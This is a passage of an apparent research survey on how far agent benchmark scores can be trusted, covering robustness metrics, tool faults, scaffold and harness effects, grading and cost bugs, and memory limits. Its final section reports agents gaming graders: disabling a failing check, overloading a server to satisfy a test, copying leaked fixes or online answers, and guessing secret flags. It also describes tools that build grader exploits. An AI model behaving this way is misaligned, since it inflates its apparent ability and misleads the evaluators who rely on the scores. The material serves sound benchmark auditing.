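Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so a less accurate agent can score higher on robustness. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 72% under perturbation has a robustness of 0.80, the ratio of the two rates, while one that stays at 40% scores 1.0. A user choosing between them needs both success rates as well as the ratio, because the first agent still solves far more tasks under perturbation.

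The cap at 1 also makes random variation look like fragility, because chance losses in the perturbed runs lower an agent's score while the cap discards chance gains. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on an agent with a 60% chance of success on each of 26 tasks. Its robustness would still average about 0.92 with one run in each condition, and about 0.96 with five. The bias is larger for weaker agents, because a few lucky or unlucky tasks change their ratio more. A paired comparison of the two conditions, with a margin of error and no cap, would avoid this problem.

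Outcome consistency gives the highest score to an agent that always fails. The score can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent that never solved a hard task begins to solve it half the time, its true consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Reliability scores may therefore have risen slowly in part because newer agents occasionally solve tasks that older ones never could. The same effect could help explain why smaller models often look more consistent. Unlike outcome consistency, pass^k gives no credit for repeated failure.

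The Brier score has a similar problem. An agent that fails every task and states zero confidence each time gets a perfect 1.0. Accurate confidence estimates help users decide whether to rely on an agent, but they shouldn't raise its rank among systems meant to complete the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately even for highly capable agents. They say capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, which agents do not reach on realistic benchmarks. Below that level, agents with similar accuracy can differ in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on ThinkingBox.

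The other objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weights or leave out measures that don't fit their purpose. This works for someone choosing an agent for a particular job, but it also means the overall score, which weights all measures equally, is a poor basis for a general ranking.

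### Harder tests of failing tools

The near-perfect scores for tool faults may be largely due to a mild test. In the published pseudocode, the software makes up to three recovery attempts before it passes an error to the agent. The attempts have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed this code, the agent received a fault on about 2% of its calls rather than 20%, and it would have encountered no faults in about 65% of 20-call episodes.

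*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used much harsher conditions. Each call had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five random faults per episode and two in a row on the same tool. It tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly customer service. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points, although some of the smallest drops could be due to chance. The table shows two models with similar success rates under normal conditions.

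| Model | Tasks | Normal | With faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | τ²-bench retail | 60.5% | 29.8% | 0.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | τ²-bench retail | 64.9% | 56.1% | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.7 | τ²-bench telecom | 89.5% | 68.4% | 0.76 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | τ²-bench telecom | 91.2% | 71.1% | 0.78 |

Faults reduced GLM-4.7's successes on retail tasks by about half and MiniMax-M2.5's by only a seventh, but they affected the two models almost equally on telecom tasks. So a robustness score from one set of tasks may not apply to another. Chen and colleagues tested none of the models in the Princeton study, so the severity of the faults may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ.

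Random faults can also reward the wrong behaviour. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even at 0.3, an agent that blindly tries each call up to three times will succeed on about 97% of its calls. A test like this mostly measures whether the agent retries, and an agent that sensibly looks for another tool gains little.

Chen and colleagues therefore define three situations that call for different responses. In the first, the original tool can still work, so the agent should retry. In the second, the tool stays blocked for the whole episode, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and ask for help. They used this impossible case only in training, because the underlying benchmarks would score an agent that correctly reports an outage as a failure, just like one that keeps trying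 until it runs out of steps.

Six of their nine fault types come with a clear signal, such as a timeout or a malformed response. The other three return incomplete, outdated or false data that looks normal. An agent can detect these only by checking the data again or comparing it with another source, and some tasks may offer no other source. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) summarizes work by Kraishan, which found that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), with 15,456 perturbed test cases, reports especially sharp drops in performance when the perturbation alters a tool's output. Its results also show that evaluators can't predict the effect of two combined perturbations from the more damaging one alone.

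Giving agents better information can reduce the losses. Chen and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B notes on alternative tools, rules for retrying and past recovery rates. Its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% on retail tasks that were not used to calculate the notes' initial statistics. However, the software updated the notes after every episode with the benchmark's result, reliable feedback that a deployed agent would rarely get.

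### Tools that change between versions

Companies add, reorganize and remove tools over time. To study the effects, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built 50 sequences of linked versions of an online shop, each starting with the same 51 tools. One update adds a capability, such as payment by instalments. The next adds shortcuts, such as a single tool that returns a customer's purchase history. The last removes tools. Every update must adjust the data, the tools and their tests together, and preserve everything it isn't meant to change.

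The grader divides each task into stages and checks whether the agent obtained the necessary facts at each one. It can't require a fixed sequence of tool calls because names and routes differ between versions. The table shows the percentage of stages completed.

| Model | Original shop | New capability | Shortcuts | Removed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
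| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

After the removals, four of the five models did worse than in the original shop. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, an increase that a success rate alone would not show. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer worked.

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to each kind of change, but the tasks also differ because the software generates them from each version's own tools. The final version also contains the earlier additions and shortcuts. Running the same requests in both versions of the shop, wherever both can fulfil them, would isolate the effect of a change better.

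Records of earlier work can also hurt performance. When Li and colleagues gave agents their histories from previous versions, most made fewer tool calls but did not complete more of the work, and some completed less. DeepSeek-V3.2 did improve, but it made more calls.

None of these updates changes the shop's policy. Li and colleagues leave policy changes to future work. An evaluator could test one by running the same requests under the 24-hour and the 12-hour cancellation limits. An agent that had memorized the usual limit would fail some of the requests.

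Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid when the model, data or tools change. Princeton researchers similarly recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals to detect declines that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### A world that changes during the episode

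In the environments discussed so far, little happens until the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which events continue whatever the agent does. The phone has 101 tools across 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. The benchmark runs on a platform introduced in *ARE* (2025) and contains 800 scenarios written by people. Another 320 come from running 160 of these under each of two altered conditions.

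Every message, booking or cancellation is an event with a timestamp. An event can happen at a fixed time or depend on an earlier one. For example, a friend may reply only after the agent has written. Some events are distractions. The agent receives notifications of new messages, cancelled rides and similar events at the start of its next step, but it has to look for other changes itself.

The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a slow model can miss a deadline. If the agent chooses to wait, the clock jumps ahead to the next event. The software can pause the clock during a response and then advance it by the time the model needed, which keeps server outages and request limits from distorting the results.

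In one scenario, the user wants the agent to ask several colleagues who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The grader accepts timed actions from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late, so the agent must order the cab between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after the wait begins.

The grader compares every action that changes something with a stored list of necessary actions. The tools, details, timing and any required order must match, but the agent can read any number of emails or calendar entries. A language model judges only flexible content, such as the wording of a message. On 450 trajectories that people had labelled, this grader had 99% precision and 95% recall. A language model that judged everything at once had 53% precision.

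This method can catch a harmful action that the agent later reverses, which a comparison of final states would miss. It also fails an agent that sends the right text through Messages if the stored solution uses Chats, so the scenario has to make the user's preference clear.

Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the models they tested, all released in 2025. Newer models probably score higher.

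| Type of scenario | GPT-5, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long series of changes | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| Searching for information | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
| Ambiguous or impossible requests | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| Adapting to new events | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |
| Acting on time | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Tool errors and distractions | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
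| Working through other agents | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Average | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 has the highest average but does poorly on timed tasks. Raising its reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its success on long series of changes from 31.9% to 69.2%, but lowered its success on timed tasks from 5.2% to zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the models spent generating text, GPT-5's timed score rose to 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow responses therefore caused many of the failures, but even without the delay, GPT-5 failed about two thirds of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 failed nearly three quarters.

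The low scores for adapting to new events are harder to interpret. In these scenarios, the situation changes after the agent has completed part of the task and reported to the user. Where the stored solution is available, the software triggers the change only if the grader has approved the first part. An agent that makes an early mistake therefore never faces the new event, but the benchmark still records a failure. If an agent completed the first part 60% of the time and the whole scenario 40% of the time, it would have adapted in two thirds of the cases where the event occurred. Reporting this conditional rate would separate adaptation from ordinary competence.

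Froger and colleagues also varied the number of tool errors and distracting events in the 160 scenarios. With none of these, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 31.2% of scenarios, compared with 35.0% at the low level, 23.8% at the medium level and 8.1% at the high level. The increase at the low level was six scenarios and could easily be chance. Princeton's formula would give the same agent a robustness of 1.0, 0.76 or 0.26, depending on the level the evaluator chose.

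## Scaffold, harness and hardware: what else the score measures

Evaluation conditions can differ even when nobody has changed them on purpose. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and the version label of one scaffold had since changed. An afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite.

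A score depends on the model, scaffold, harness and machine, but leaderboards usually name only the model, or the model and the scaffold. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a leaderboard for the command-line benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and at 80.5% with the benchmark developers' scaffold, Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of ±2.3 points, so the ranges overlap. The table has no column for the grading software or the machine.

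### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make such comparisons possible. They ran 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

HAL's harness can run any scaffold that provides a single function that takes a task and returns an answer. A translation layer lets the scaffold call models from different companies. Each task runs in its own container or virtual machine, and using hundreds of machines at once cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. The harness also logs every model call and totals the tokens and cost.

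This design lets researchers change the model while keeping the scaffold fixed, or the reverse. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a specialized scaffold with their own Generalist, which uses the same general tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialized scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' code and data. The Generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

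On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. Kapoor and colleagues present the difference in cost as an effect of the scaffold, but the two runs also used different models.

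A scaffold can also conflict with the benchmark's instructions. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

### How far the scaffold moves the score

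In December 2025, HAL's developers reported a much larger effect in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, had run four Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, HAL's specialized scaffold. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two scaffolds as a number of tasks out of 45.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks |
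|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |

Opus 4.5 appears to be worse than the older Opus 4.1 when both run with CORE-Agent, but it is far ahead with Claude Code. The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

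The result for Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence that scaffolds can reverse a ranking. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* shows a single run for each of these entries, and a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code, and with its high reasoning setting it scored no higher in either of HAL's scaffolds.

The team then reviewed Opus 4.5's failures by hand, accepted correct answers that the grader had rejected and removed one impossible task. This raised the score from 78% to 95%. The new score is not comparable with those in the other rows, because the failures there did not get the same review.

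In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether changing the scaffold (which they call the harness) affects outcomes more than rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same agent typically reversed 13% of outcomes. Changing the scaffold also reversed 13%, and changing the model reversed 26%.

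These reversals mostly cancelled out. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2). For a single model, however, Liu and Han could usually rule out only differences larger than 5 points.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because of a limit on response length. When a response was cut off at the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Cut-off responses ended 34 OpenCode episodes, 33 of which failed. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with which OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

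Costs sometimes differed much more than success rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, without a detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a light scaffold isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps while Claude Code took 104, and it used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

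Other evidence is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own scaffolds, did not outperform METR's default scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the average reward on τ-bench varied by 0.267 between the scaffolds supplied with the benchmark.

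These results are compatible if well-developed scaffolds perform similarly but a poorly matched one can do much worse. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. CORE-Agent may have been similarly mismatched with Opus 4.5. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or from a poor match between the model and the scaffold.

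### An agent that often went ungraded

In November 2026, Liu traced a gap between two scaffolds in HAL's airline results to the grading software. The Generalist had trailed Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for τ-bench, by 13 points on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, which seemed to show another large effect of the scaffold. Liu's audit recalculated results from the published records of HAL and τ²-bench, without running any agents, and found four errors, all of which produced plausible numbers.

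τ-bench calculates the reward only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist instead finishes its work, sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the marker, so the grader never checks the database and the harness records a failure. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

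Liu replayed the recorded actions of the ungraded episodes and graded them by the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. For the nine models tested in both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
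| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. On these, τ-bench passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, which is how an agent that did nothing could score 38%. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, because of 23 episodes in which it had made the necessary change. Liu's correction scores both scaffolds by the same rule, but the 13-point gain overstates how much completed work the original score had missed.

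### Costs counted twice

When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper library, HAL's software can log one entry for the wrapper and another for the call inside it. Both entries list the same tokens for the same response. HAL added up all the entries, so it counted such calls twice.

The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and correct in 46. For example, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed $149.98 for a Claude Opus 4.1 run that cost $74.99.

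The error doubled the cost of some runs but not others, depending on the software they used, so it distorted comparisons between agents. A $75 run counted twice looks more expensive than a $100 run counted once, which can move an agent on or off the cost-accuracy frontier. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the most expensive run was rarely on the frontier depends on these totals. It may still hold after a recalculation, because the models' prices differ by far more than a factor of two, but the positions of individual models could change. The error also doubled token counts, so the frontier based on tokens needs recalculating too.

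### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's grader determines the correct final database by resetting the data and carrying out the reference actions in the same environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to a list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's own actions. The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence.

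Measuring path length from these records would count the grader's steps as the agent's, and a model trained on them would be trained partly on the answer key. For tasks with at least two reference actions, Liu replayed the stored actions and got the recorded reward in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the figure rose to 92%.

Cutting off the end of each record does not fix the problem. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran immediately and the harness added the Generalist's closing message afterwards, so the grader's actions are in the middle of the record. The first version of Liu's audit looked for them only at the end and misclassified 73 episodes as ungraded.

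### New grading code for old episodes

After correcting a grader, developers can rescore saved episodes instead of running the agents again. Liu found three kinds of problem with rescoring in τ²-bench.

- In the banking tasks, the developers announced that they had corrected the grader and that old and new scores were not comparable. The correction still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
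- In the airline tasks, an update changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without a warning about comparability. Applying them to 800 old episodes changed 77 verdicts, in both directions, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- In the telecom tasks, the software failed to recognize four files recorded in "solo" mode, where the agent works without a simulated customer. It rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so the replayed calls to those tools failed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17.

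The banking scores changed because the grading improved, and the telecom scores changed because the software recreated the wrong environment. A reader who sees only the new totals can't tell which of these happened. In both cases, a table that mixes old and new scores ranks agents partly by when the developers graded them.

### The response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. By October 7, the maintainers had reproduced all three and added warnings to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. As of November 3, the maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records, and τ²-bench's developers had not yet approved a proposed fix for the telecom error.

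Most of the checks Liu proposes need only a few lines of code:

- Report the share of episodes that the grader examined. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have revealed the Generalist's problem immediately.
- Count each model response once, and publish the ratio between the total over all log entries and the total without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two suggests double counting.
- Label every recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
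- State the grader's version with each score, and list every verdict that changes when a new version grades old episodes.
- Store known errors inside the downloadable archive, because a warning on a website does not reach someone who has already copied the data.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, has a version-numbering system that would help when a grader changes. A new first number means evaluators must rerun their agents, for instance because the tasks or the available memory have changed. A new second number means they only need to regrade old episodes, and a new third means existing results remain valid.

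Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the audit does not show how common such errors are. Liu could do the audit only because both projects had published detailed records. A leaderboard that publishes only scores could contain the same errors, and outsiders could not find them.

### Memory limits and crashes

The machine an agent runs on can change its score even when the grader works correctly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports an experiment on this. While setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

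The difference came from how the software enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum, above which the software shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an episode. The official leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

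Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the increase. The rest must have come from agents solving tasks that they could not solve with less memory.

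One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some LLMs start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works under generous resource limits, but under strict ones the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other LLMs write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The resource limits therefore affect which approach succeeds.

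Either setting can be right. A company with small servers may want to know which agents can work within strict limits, while a researcher studying a model's best performance would choose generous ones. But the two settings test different things, and without the resource limits, readers can't tell from a score which one the evaluator tested.

Anthropic recommends setting the maximum resource allocation above the guaranteed amount, but not so high that the success rate changes by more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount removed nearly two thirds of the errors without a detectable change in success. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted this method and also gives agents eight hours per task, so that leading models rarely run out of time.

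The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the success rate by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Confidence intervals and reruns on the same machine do not reveal this effect, because every run has the same limits.

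### When the model behind the name changes

Many evaluators use models that run on another company's servers, and that company can change the model. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, which hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version the day the update was released, but kept the old name. Evaluations of "DeepSeek R1" on Together AI from before and after that day therefore tested different models.

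OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to several hosting companies, could send one request to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy. Lower precision saves memory but can change the model's output. Recording the run date would help with Together AI's change, but not with a switch between requests within an episode. To prevent such a switch, the evaluator has to fix the hosting company and the precision in advance.

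Hosting companies also limit how many requests a customer can send. If the scaffold neither retries a rejected request nor reports the error, the harness records a wrong answer even though the model never received the request. Running many episodes in parallel makes rejections more likely and can therefore affect the score.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can allow for these differences only if evaluators describe their set-ups. In their audit of May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, such as MMLU. They used five categories:

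- the version of the benchmark, its tasks and its grader
- the scaffold and the environment
- the model's settings
- the cost
- a breakdown of failures

Each category received 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial or 1 for full. The category for scaffold and environment did not apply to the static benchmarks. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20.

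None of the eight agent papers identified the exact container image of its environment. Several gave a name and a label such as "latest", but developers can later attach the same label to a different image. A digest, a code computed from the image's contents, would identify it permanently.

All eight agent papers scored zero for the cost of running the models, while the static papers averaged 0.5. This comparison is not entirely fair, because one static paper received full credit for reporting the computation used in *training*, but SWE-bench's paper received none for similar information. The gap between the two groups doesn't depend on cost, though, since leaving it out raises the overall averages to 0.47 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the static ones.

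One person scored all the papers in a single pass, and some decisions could have gone the other way. AgentBench received full credit for its model settings, although it did not give the date of its runs or the software that ran the open models. It received no credit for cost, although it gave the approximate number of calls to a model. For OSWorld and the machine-learning benchmark MLE-bench, the scorer used only the abstract and the project's code page because the web versions of the papers did not load. The sample is small and includes only papers that introduced benchmarks, so it does not show how well later users of those benchmarks report their results.

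The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend having the harness write the disclosure record automatically, so that authors don't have to remember each detail. They provide about 30 lines of example code for each of two existing agent tools.

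## Shortcuts, leaked answers and exploitable graders

An agent can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to test, even when the harness and the machine work as intended. The answers may have been in the model's training data, the agent may find them during the episode, or it may satisfy the grader without doing the task. These problems need different remedies. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up an answer but doesn't remove what the model has memorized, and keeping tasks secret doesn't fix a grader that accepts unfinished work.

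### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, so a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. Liu and colleagues held back AgentBench's test set when they released their preprint in 2023 but made it public with the conference version, so newer models may have seen its tasks. (AgentRL's training on the same environments is different, because the model still has to solve new tasks.)

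Holding back the test set would not have protected SWE-bench, because programmers had already published the fixes on GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for memorized tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the details, including the correct fix, and prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

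All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was given little more than a task's identification number and produced details of the description and the exact change to the code, which is hard to explain without memorization. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the code that every agent receives. The quotation proves that the model had memorized part of the project, but not that it had memorized the fix.

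OpenAI's researchers had first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of Django that might have such a parameter. If memorized information explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the score, and it may also have helped on easier tasks. Django's public release notes describe the parameter, so removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data might not fix this problem.

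### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also find an answer that its model has never seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this *solution contamination*. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs where an agent working on AssistantBench located the correct answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. Scale AI caught models doing the same, and according to CAISI, performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

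The answer may also be inside the environment. A software project normally stores a record of every change, and SWE-bench's copies contained changes made after the issue was reported, including the fix. In 2025, users noticed agents searching these records. SWE-bench's maintainers called the leak a bug in their code for removing later changes, and patched it. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had claimed a score of 81.4%, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history and would have scored about 61% without them.

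Zhu and colleagues describe a less visible leak in KernelBench, where the correct answers were left in the graphics processor's memory. A program that reads those answers could copy the correct output each time, so varying the test inputs more would not reliably expose it.

### Graders that accept unsolved tasks

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without solving a single task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by checklist co-author Kang, traces this to insecure storage of the test files, which lets an agent alter the tests used to grade it.

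Agents can also exploit a gap between what the designer wants and what the grader checks. In one SWE-bench task that CAISI reviewed, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that triggered a built-in check, but it disabled the check instead. In a CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific vulnerability to make a server stop responding. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the grader recorded a success because the server had stopped responding.

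The broadest audit comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that an early version scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. The next month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to ten benchmarks with an automated tool called BenchJack.

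BenchJack uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, then builds an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the official harness and can use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, and its exploits scored nearly 100% on nine of them. The exploit for AgentBench scored below 90% because the benchmark's tasks differ so much from one another, though it still passed every database task.

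The table groups the ten benchmarks by the main flaws behind these scores.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can change | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The grader executes or unsafely processes the agent's output | NetArena, AgentBench |
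| The grader uses weak text matching | WebArena |
| The grading rules have gaps | MLE-Bench |

SWE-bench Verified illustrates the second flaw. Its tests run in a container that the agent's patch can modify. Before grading, the harness restores the official test files but leaves other files the agent has added. One short file could therefore change the reported result of every test to a pass. Unlike the weak tests described earlier, which run properly but miss mistakes, this flaw would remain even if the tests were perfect.

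These scores measure how easily an agent could exploit the graders. They are not evidence that any published result is false. BenchJack could study a benchmark's source code in advance, while an agent in an ordinary episode usually gets only its task, with no instruction to look for flaws.

The same caution applies to *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of exploitable command-line tasks. The paper started with 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and ran over 40,000 trials with a prompt that encouraged agents to look for exploits. It identified 331 exploitable environments, about 18% of the tasks.

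### What models have been seen to do

Cheating rates are much lower in studies of agents that nobody had told to cheat, at least for older models. In November 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation logs and had people check the successful cases. Out of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 copied from a newer version of the code in two, and o4-mini passed the tests in five without properly fixing the issue. These cases would change either model's score by about one point at most.

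Failed attempts were more common. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one task, but no guess succeeded. Failed guesses don't raise the score, but they suggest what a model might do with a weaker grader.

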